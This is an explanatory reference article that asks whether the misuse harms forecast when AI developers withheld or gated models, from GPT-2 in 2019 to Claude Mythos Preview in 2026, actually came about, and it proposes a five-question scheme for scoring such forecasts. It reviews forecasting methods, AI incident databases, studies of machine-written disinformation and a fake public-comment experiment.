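# Did the predicted harms of withheld or delayed AI models arrive?

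## Why models were held back, and how a vague warning can be scored

Companies that build artificial intelligence models usually release them soon after training. Since 2019, some have instead announced certain models, shown what they can do, and then withheld them from the public or released them in stages, saying that people would misuse them. OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 when it held back GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user types, because its staff worried about machine-written fake news. As the technology changed, developers and their critics also warned of fraud with cloned voices, sexual pictures of real people, forged video before elections and, in 2026, cyberattacks with a model that finds flaws in software.

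Each of these decisions relied on a release-risk forecast, a prediction, made when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, of the harm it would cause in public hands. Most of these forecasts are now old enough to check, but few included a date, a number or a named culprit, so anyone checking them must first decide what would count as correct.

### What a developer can do with a finished model

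Training a model produces a file of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file private and let people send requests to the model over the internet, through a website or an API, which is an interface for other programs.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the options for releasing a system from least to most open. The least open option gives nobody outside the company access. The next options are staged release, use through the developer's own site, use through an API, and downloadable weights. The most open option also makes the training data and everything else public.

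A withheld model is one that its developer announced but did not release to the public, either for a stated period or permanently. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps, by size, features or group of users, and watches for misuse between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and did research with outside partners in the meantime. Gated access means that people can use the model only through the developer's own service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) justifies gated access on the grounds that a developer who controls the interface can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself.

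Publishing a model's weights is the only release step that a developer cannot reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that people download more than three million times a month. A developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people who hold those copies can pass them on through file-sharing networks. They can also switch off any filter that came with the model, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data) until it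 stops refusing requests. If a developer discovers after an open release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) can only recommend measures in the wider ecosystem.

A developer who withholds a model unnecessarily can release it later, but published weights can't be recalled. It can therefore be sensible to withhold a model over a fairly small chance of serious harm, which matters when judging the forecasts.

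Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Solaiman writes that it concentrates power in a few rich companies and makes systems difficult to audit from outside. She also notes that developers withhold parts of their systems because of competition and intellectual property as well as misuse, so a public warning may not fully explain why a model was withheld.

| Model (developer) | Announced | First restriction | Wider release |
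|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI), text | February 2019 | Staged release in four sizes | Largest size, with open weights, November 2019 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), text | May 2020 | Gated access through an API, with a waiting list | Waiting list dropped, November 2021 |
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI), images | April 2022 | Gated access with a waiting list | Waiting list dropped, September 2022 |
| Imagen (Google), images | May 2022 | Withheld | Later versions through Google's cloud service, from 2023 |
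| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI), images | August 2022 | Staged release | Open weights, the same month |
| Voicebox (Meta), voice | June 2023 | Withheld | None in the following year |
| Sora (OpenAI), video | February 2024 | Access for testers and selected artists | Paying ChatGPT subscribers, December 2024 |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI), voice | March 2024 | Gated access for a few partners | None in the following year |
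| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), software flaws | April 2026 | Gated access for selected organisations | None planned at the announcement |

The restrictions differed considerably in strength. Stability AI had planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its servers.

### Putting a number on "could"

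People who study forecasting are mostly interested in calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, works on a single forecast. It is (p − outcome)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the event does not happen and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does. Answering "50%" to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

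A typical warning, such as "this model could be used to impersonate people," gives no probability, so whoever scores it has to supply one.

| Reading of "could" | Score if the harm never comes | Score if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the harm never comes, the developer looks like an excellent forecaster if we read its warning as a low probability and a poor one if we read it as a high probability. Averaging over many forecasts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company issues ten such warnings and three come true. Its score depends on the probability we assign to the warnings, even though its words and actions are the same in every case. If we read each warning as 10%, the average score is 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%, and the company underestimated the risk. At 70%, the average is 0.37, and the company was alarmist. At 30%,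 the average is 0.21, and the company was perfectly calibrated.

Taken literally, "could" is even harder to score, because it only asserts that something is possible. The warning counts as true whether or not the harm has happened yet, and without a deadline it can never be marked wrong.

This is not always evasion. Given the asymmetry between withholding and publishing, a developer may honestly mean a 10% chance of harm and still think that is enough to keep a model back. If that estimate is right, the harm would not occur nine times out of ten, and a critic who took the warning to mean 70% would count each of those cases as a false alarm.

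### Earlier attempts to score old predictions

Arb Research, a small consultancy, faced the same problem with older material in 2022, when it scored the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study, and published his reading of it that June in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. By his account, Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and left out their fiction. Its staff extracted predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. Scorers marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

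Karnofsky scored the predictions about events at least thirty years away by dividing the number of correct ones by the total of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out the ambiguous ones. In the sixth column below, ambiguous predictions count as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Karnofsky's hit rate | Ambiguous as misses | Hit rate, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
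| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky thought this was respectable for men who were making casual guesses. He was impressed by Asimov's predictions, less impressed by Clarke's, and thought Heinlein's were bad.

A few months later, the software engineer Dan Luu concluded that, contrary to Karnofsky and Arb, the record of futurists is overall quite bad, as Linch (2022) summarizes in the link post *Dan Luu*. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Of the predictions precise enough to grade, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's predictions came from a list that one of his associates had cited to support a claimed accuracy of 86%.

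Luu also objected that Karnofsky had excluded near misses instead of counting them as misses. Even if every ambiguous case is counted as wrong, the three writers' scores fall by only three to nine points, which can't explain the gap between 44% and 7%. Much of the rest comes from which people were chosen and how generously a scorer reads their predictions. In 1949, eight years before Sputnik, Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb's scorer took him to mean travel for the masses and marked him wrong, while another reader took him to mean any space travel at all and thought he was right.

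Two scorers can use the same rules and still disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat part of Arb's work on one newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb's scorers gave the same mark to seven of the ten predictions they both found. The sample is tiny, but three disagreements out of ten is a lot when the only marks are right, wrong and in between. Spicer considers a Brier score inappropriate for material like this but thinks subjective marks can still be informative.

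When a forecast states no confidence level, its score depends on the level the scorer assumes, as an older case shows. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts, and a 2002 study judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser (2017) took the forecasts to express 90 to 95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, the average Brier score would be 0.45, but at 50% it would be 0.25. Karnofsky answers that overconfidence should be judged separately, because overconfident forecasters can still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to be right.

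Karnofsky's point about separate marks applies to release-risk forecasts, but none of these hit rates do. The science fiction writers were guessing at technology decades ahead, while an AI company is guessing what people will do with a model it has already built.

### Five questions for each forecast

The scheme below is original to this reference, and someone else might choose different cut-off points. It consists of five questions about each forecast, each answered yes, partly, no or cannot tell. It does not produce a probability.

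1. Kind of harm: did this kind of harm occur?
2. Actor: were the people who did it the ones named in the forecast?
3. Timing: when did it occur? "Yes" means within twelve months of the announcement, "partly" means later but by December 2026, and "no" means not by then.
4. Magnitude: was it as large as the words implied?
5. Link: did it come from the withheld model ("yes"), from a comparable one ("partly") or from neither ("no")?

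"Cannot tell" applies when evidence is missing or when the forecast lacked the detail needed to answer the question, for instance because it named no actor. The twelve months for Claude Mythos Preview have not ended yet.

In an invented case, a company in March 2021 withholds a model that writes customer reviews, warning that criminal gangs could flood online shops with fake praise. In November 2022, investigators find 4,000 machine-written reviews among the 50 million on one online shop. Small traders had posted them to help their own sales, using a rival company's open-weight model.

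The warning scores "yes" on the kind of harm but "no" on the actor, because the reviews came from traders rather than gangs. It scores "partly" on timing, at twenty months, and "no" on magnitude, because fewer than one review in ten thousand is not a flood. The link also scores "partly", because a comparable model did the writing. Journalists could therefore report in good faith either that the warning had come true or that it had been empty.

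The five answers shouldn't be added into a total, because they bear on different questions. The kind of harm is relevant to whether the company understood its technology, but magnitude and link matter much more in judging whether withholding the model was worth it.

### Three ways to get the answers wrong

Fake reviews, forged photographs and telephone fraud all existed long before language models. Finding that a predicted kind of harm occurred therefore means little without knowing the marginal harm, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step test for open-weights models around this idea. An analyst has to name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the risk that exists without the model, describe the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state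 the remaining uncertainties. They applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Researchers might show, for example, that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the open internet.

The test sometimes supports a warning. People had used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent for years before 2022, and one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such pictures of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk from open image models, because these let non-experts easily make pictures of a particular person. They found that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, but they were writing in February 2024, two years before Claude Mythos Preview.

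The estimated harm also depends on the baseline. Comparing open weights with gated access to the same model usually gives a smaller number than comparing the model with a world that lacks it. In scoring, magnitude must therefore mean the increase in a harm, wherever anyone measured the level beforehand.

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Engineers spent years repairing systems, little broke on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. Withheld models raise the same problem because the developer who gives the warning also acts on it. If GPT-2 is withheld and no flood of fake news follows, that outcome is equally consistent with a successful precaution and a false alarm.

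We can partly test whether holding a model back prevented the predicted harm, because someone usually releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions eventually. If the harm still doesn't occur, the original precaution is very unlikely to be the reason. The test is only partial because the warning may have prevented the harm in another way, by prompting websites to build detectors or legislators to pass laws. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to expect such changes in defences. In any case, a "no" for a model that stayed closed should count for less than a "no" for one whose weights anyone could download.

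The remaining mistake would be to score a warning by counting incidents. Two public collections make this easy, but both depend on the news. The AI Incident Database takes submissions, mainly press articles, which editors review and group into incidents. Under its *Editorial and Research Guide*, editors count a later article about the same event as another report rather than a new incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 962 incidents there in March 2025, with one to 58 reports each, and warned that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 about a year later. They also found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, most of them passing on an article they had happened to read.

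The other collection is automated and belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly have followed) and everything else. The system looks back only four days, so an article that appears later is likely to become a separate event, and one long-running scandal can produce several entries. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, which makes it harder to compare 2023 with 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

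The AI Incident Database thus grew by about half in little more than a year. That may reflect more harm, more people using AI at the same rate of harm, or more attention from journalists and contributors, and Mengesha and colleagues stress that a raw count mixes all three. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes biases in both directions, with public interest in AI increasing reports and single incidents attracting less coverage once AI becomes routine. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the OECD's entries into 14 themes, from child safety to cyberattacks, and found that attention also shifts between subjects. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

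Counting database entries can mislead because one entry may cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users.

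Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound, which seems right. An entry can show that a kind of harm occurred, and often who was behind it and when, but not how common it is. An empty search result shows very little. A harm enters a database only after people discover it, recognise AI as the cause, and report it. That will happen when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but often not with an influence operation, an organised and usually covert attempt to sway a public with deceptive content or accounts, because the people who run it try to keep it hidden.

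## GPT-2, 2019: the forecast of machine-written fake news

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit lab little known outside its field, announced GPT-2. The program predicts the next word of a text, and it can repeat that step to turn a headline into several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages. The lab estimated that about half of the program's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The failures included descriptions of fires burning under water.

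In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released samples and a much smaller version of GPT-2 but withheld the full model. Axios wrote in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that it knew of no earlier case in which a major research group had kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

OpenAI listed four ways in which people might misuse such models:

- generating misleading news articles
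- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which means messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

OpenAI did not predict when the harms it listed would occur, which malicious actors would use a text generator, or how much text they would produce. It did write that it feared misuse "at scale", and that malicious actors, some of them political, were already using fake accounts to harass people. It called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. VentureBeat reported that two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, explained that the lab was not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm.

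It is also unclear whether the forecast was about GPT-2 or text generators in general. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later said they worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2. Misuse of any later text model would support that broader forecast, but only misuse of GPT-2 or something like it would support a forecast about GPT-2.

### Four releases in nine months

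GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. OpenAI announced the staged release in May 2019, after releasing the smallest model.

| Month (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for training detectors |
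| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and an updated report |

OpenAI had four outside partners, all universities or institutes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report that accompanied the last release, presents their findings and OpenAI's own. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could reproduce the largest model whether or not OpenAI published it, and some already had by then.

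### The critics

The most dramatic forecast came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2. In an article that was out by 15 February, he told the news site The Verge that people could now fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* quoted him to support withholding the full model.

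Howard (2019) was more specific on his own site. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, he wrote on 15 February, "I'm sure it will be used maliciously". He thought the most likely culprit was a foreign power that would pay to escalate its existing disinformation campaigns. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he estimated that a copy might need eighty processors for a month, which would cost around $50,000 to rent. He doubled that to around $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

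A price of $100,000 keeps out students and small organisations but not governments. For that reason Howard, although certain the model would be misused, did not know whether OpenAI should release it. Releasing it would make the misuse happen sooner, but keeping it secret would leave the targets of misuse with weaker defences and less understanding of the technology.

Other researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger or was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision to withhold the model "Malicious BS" in a tweet (quoted in a Verge article reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019). She argued that it hurt academics and students with few resources and did little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

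Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument that February in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, an essay that Zeus News carries in full. He had taken the risk of machine-written deception seriously since 2015, when he trained a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he saw GPT-2 as ordinary progress that any of tens of equally strong labs might produce in "a month or two", so he thought OpenAI gained nothing by keeping it private.

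Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, came closest to predicting that little harm would follow. In his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, also from February 2019, he separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. He wrote that Photoshop had not ruined society and predicted that, with text too, "society will simply learn to become more skeptical". He also judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for malicious people to use directly. The best-known sample, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, gives the animals one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed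 to a release date. The digital-rights group EFF also complained that OpenAI had given no date or plan.

The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity had some basis. It briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories all appeared on the same day, and the researcher Matt Gardner complained on 19 February that he knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. OpenAI's worry may still have been sincere, and Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. Either way, the company's motive does not affect whether its forecast came true.

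KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) raises a more useful objection. One well-made fake video can sway people, but fake text has to appear in bulk to matter, because a person could have written a single piece. This applies the idea of marginal harm to text. A single false article written with GPT-2 would be weak evidence for OpenAI's forecast. Evidence that people used GPT-2 to produce fake text in volumes or at costs that human writers could not match would be much stronger.

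### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether GPT-2's articles could convince people. In their first experiments, the model continued a real New York Times story, and a person picked the most readable results, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the machine's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper.

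The forecast was about automation, however, so a second survey, in October, used stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. About 200 people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

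| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Only the first of the two gains was statistically significant. But 19 readers gave the largest model full marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

Many readers could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others noticed errors but still trusted the story because it seemed plausible. Several suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the author might not be human. They read the story eight months after newspapers around the world had run headlines about GPT-2, so Zhang's public scepticism had evidently not reached them.

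OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish the largest model, which makes sense because the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But the scores only compare versions of GPT-2 with each other, on a single news story, so they can't measure how much the models as a whole added to what a paid human writer could do, which is what mattered in February. Kreps also pointed out in a piece for the think tank Brookings that people may find a text believable without changing their minds.

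### Propaganda to order, and a detector

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied a narrower threat, machine-written extremist text. They collected four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. They prompted every copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, and joined four answers into one text. They made about 50 texts per ideology and checked them with keyword counts and software that sorts documents by topic.

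The copies quickly picked up their sources' vocabulary and mostly kept to the intended ideology. However, one text from the white supremacist model attacked imperialism and Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam, possibly because its training material included a manifesto that quotes its opponents to refute them. The study showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could automate propaganda. It did not examine whether any group wanted to, when its members already wrote plenty by hand.

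OpenAI meanwhile built a detector, which identified text from the largest model about 95% of the time. Most of its flags could still be wrong, because machine-written posts may be a small share of everything on a website. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about nine in ten flags in this example would be right.

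The 95% accuracy also depended on long passages. Accuracy reached only about 90% at 70 words, which is longer than most social media posts. OpenAI accepted that websites would have to combine the detector with human judgment and with signs such as how many accounts share one internet address. Platforms already used such signs against spam from human writers and simpler programs, and those signs work no matter how well the text is written.

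### "No strong evidence of misuse so far"

OpenAI reported this finding when it released the largest model in November, but its significance depends on where the lab had looked. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into three groups by skill. The least skilled were curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources. The middle group were moderately good programmers who could build a tool for, say, posting spam. The most capable were well-funded organisations with long-term aims, such as hacking groups working for governments.

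OpenAI's staff monitored public websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. On the forums they found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but hardly anyone had a plan, and there was no clear sign of people sharing malicious code. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of GPT-2, so OpenAI's warning may have given some would-be misusers the idea.

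Forum monitoring works best for detecting people who plan in public. Government agencies and professional criminal groups don't, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They had heard that several governments were experimenting with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not report what for. Monitoring would also miss a spammer who downloaded the model and used it without discussing it, particularly if readers took the output for human writing.

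The finding is also limited mostly to the two smallest models, which OpenAI released first because it considered them the least dangerous. During the nine months of monitoring, the public never had the largest model and had the 774-million-parameter version for less than three months.

### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

A Harvard undergraduate used the smallest version of GPT-2 to submit many fake public comments to a US government website in the last week of October 2019, days before OpenAI reported its finding.

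US federal agencies must consider public comments before making certain decisions. Idaho had asked for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, and to add work-reporting requirements. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss describes downloading 18,896 comments on similar proposals from 17 other states, replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's, and fine-tuning the model on the result. The model produced 179,034 different comments. He read about 2,000 and kept the best 1,001.

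A second program on an old laptop then submitted the comments at random intervals over four days. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from Weiss's address, so the program continued through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and was not blocked again. When the comment period closed, his 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the site had received. Some presented invented experience as fact, such as a social worker's 35 years of helping families. Weiss had put hidden tags in all of his comments, and he told the agency which ones to withdraw.

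He also tested whether people could spot the fakes. He recruited 198 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 108 who correctly sorted at least five of six easy examples. They then judged a random selection of fake and real comments, with a cash bonus for high scores. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance.

The experiment bears on three of the 2019 arguments. Zhang had expected awareness to protect people, but these readers knew that some comments came from a bot, had practised on examples, and still could not tell. OpenAI had just concluded that less skilled misusers were a less immediate threat than it had first thought, but Weiss, who described himself to the Harvard Gazette (2020) as "a very novice coder", used free code that someone else had shared online. OpenAI had also staged the release on the assumption that larger models were more dangerous. For short texts on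 a narrow subject, fine-tuning and an evening or two of hand-picking made up for the small size of the model that OpenAI had released on the first day.

GPT-2 added less harm than the 55% suggests, because people could already flood comment sites on a far larger scale before it existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule against internet providers favouring some websites. Campaigners had generated about 96% of them by swapping synonyms in a template. Analysts could recognise those comments afterwards by their repeated phrases, whereas Weiss's GPT-2 comments were varied enough to have no such pattern. A test that asks visitors to prove they are human, which the Medicaid site lacked, would have hindered both efforts.

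Other researchers also got deceptive text out of the smallest model. One group fine-tuned it to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that readers found convincing, according to a summary by Solaiman and colleagues. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who considered the "too dangerous" headlines overwrought, entered the claim that vaccines cause autism into an online demo of a reduced version. The demo returned a fluent passage about brain damage and dead infants.

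The deceptive uses of GPT-2 documented in detail are demonstrations like these. They show that the model could do what OpenAI feared, at least on a small scale and with some human help. They don't count as the predicted harm, because the people involved were studying deception and Weiss undid what he had done.

### Jack Clark looks back

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and its main public defender in the argument over GPT-2. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375*, the 3 June issue of his newsletter, that he and his colleagues had used the model to make "some very confident claims" about AI safety and policy.

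The 2019 announcement reads differently. In it, OpenAI wrote about experiments and admitted doubt. Perhaps Clark was remembering what the team believed, or what it said in meetings and interviews, more than what it published. Readers could find support in the writing of OpenAI's staff for taking the warning to mean either 10% or 70%.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's main conclusion that forecasts by people who understand a technology well will eventually come true, but "we have a poor record" of working out when, at what scale and how severe the effects will be. Clark compared this to financial trading, where someone can be right about a price and still go bankrupt waiting for it to move. He called using imagined future risks to justify present policy a big problem, since governments seldom give up powers. He still supported one recommendation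 from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

Clark is right about the direction. People did later use language models for spam, phishing and influence operations, though mostly models much stronger than GPT-2. His verdict on timing and scale is, if anything, too generous to the original announcement, because OpenAI gave no date or quantity in 2019 that could turn out to be wrong.

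### The five questions

Howard's forecast is easier to score than OpenAI's because he named a culprit and described a scale.

| Question | OpenAI | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Actor | Cannot tell: it named none | Yes: groups linked to foreign states did use text models |
| Timing | Partly: after the first twelve months | Partly: after the first twelve months |
| Magnitude | Cannot tell: "at scale", with no figure | No: machine text has not drowned out all other speech |
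| Link to GPT-2 | No: later, stronger models | No: later, stronger models |

The timing would be "yes" if Weiss's comments counted as harm, since he sent them within nine months. The "no" for the link is less certain than it looks, because nobody would bother to document petty spam from a free model, though a flood would have been hard to miss.

The sceptics' claims were mostly about withholding, and those held up well. Anandkumar and Lipton expected others to copy the model, and by August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had, though Lipton's estimate of a "month or two" was somewhat optimistic. Zhang was right that society would survive GPT-2 but wrong about the reason, at least in 2019, when readers were not suspicious of machine-written text and could not recognise it. Lipton explicitly avoided the mistake of concluding from GPT-2 that text generators in general were harmless.

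GPT-2 itself did little damage, probably because its longer texts were often incoherent unless a person selected among them, and because people who wanted to deceive in bulk already had cheaper methods. OpenAI's nine-month delay probably isn't the reason, since the predicted flood of fake news did not come from GPT-2 even after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model.

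## GPT-3 behind a gate, and the misuse that followed

In May 2020, six months after publishing the largest GPT-2, OpenAI announced its successor, GPT-3. Both models predict the next word of a text, but GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt most writing tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI kept the weights private. From 11 June 2020, approved customers could send text to the model through an API, and everyone else had to wait for an invitation.

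### Why OpenAI sold access instead

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement when it launched the service: it needed income to pay for its research, the model was so large that only big companies could have run a published copy, and it could cut off customers who misused the service. The first two reasons have nothing to do with danger, so restricting access to GPT-3 is weaker evidence of what OpenAI feared than its refusal to publish GPT-2 was.

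OpenAI predicted little in its launch post. It listed uses it would shut down, including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and admitted that it could not anticipate everything. Developers had to submit each application for review before launching it. Reviewers asked who the users would be and how open-ended the application was, because OpenAI thought a tool for producing large amounts of text on any subject was especially easy to abuse.

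One of OpenAI's safeguards, a cap on the length of text that applications could produce, rested on a specific prediction. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that OpenAI's staff had focused on long texts because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. OpenAI's first detection tools also looked for the risks it had anticipated, such as misleading political content.

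A cap like this is easy to get around by joining several answers into one text, as the Middlebury researchers had done with GPT-2.

### Two forecasts of automated propaganda

OpenAI gave outside researchers free access to GPT-3 while the public was still waiting for it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns and published the results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*.

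| Task | GPT-3's performance, as CSET judged it |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Expand a headline into a medium-length story | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Invent material for a conspiracy theory such as QAnon | A good imitation of the style, with unknown effects on followers |
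| Write messages that divide people by race or religion | Credible within minutes, with a human partner |
| Change people's opinions | Effective in a survey, with a human partner |

For the last task, GPT-3 wrote short messages about two foreign-policy questions and people picked the best ones. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five of the messages. This is a large effect, but someone posting from fake accounts can't ensure that people read the messages, as a survey can.

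CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation campaign but could help them write many more passable messages. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers did not think any existing system could take over all the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a well-known campaign around the 2016 US election. They regarded their results as a low estimate, because a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. They claimed only the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of a flood of automated propaganda, and almost no outcome could prove that claim wrong.

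Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, who worked at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, made stronger claims in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). In October 2021 they held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on AI, disinformation and policy, who had received a draft paper beforehand. They then spent more than a year on the report, which presents their own views rather than a consensus of the workshop.

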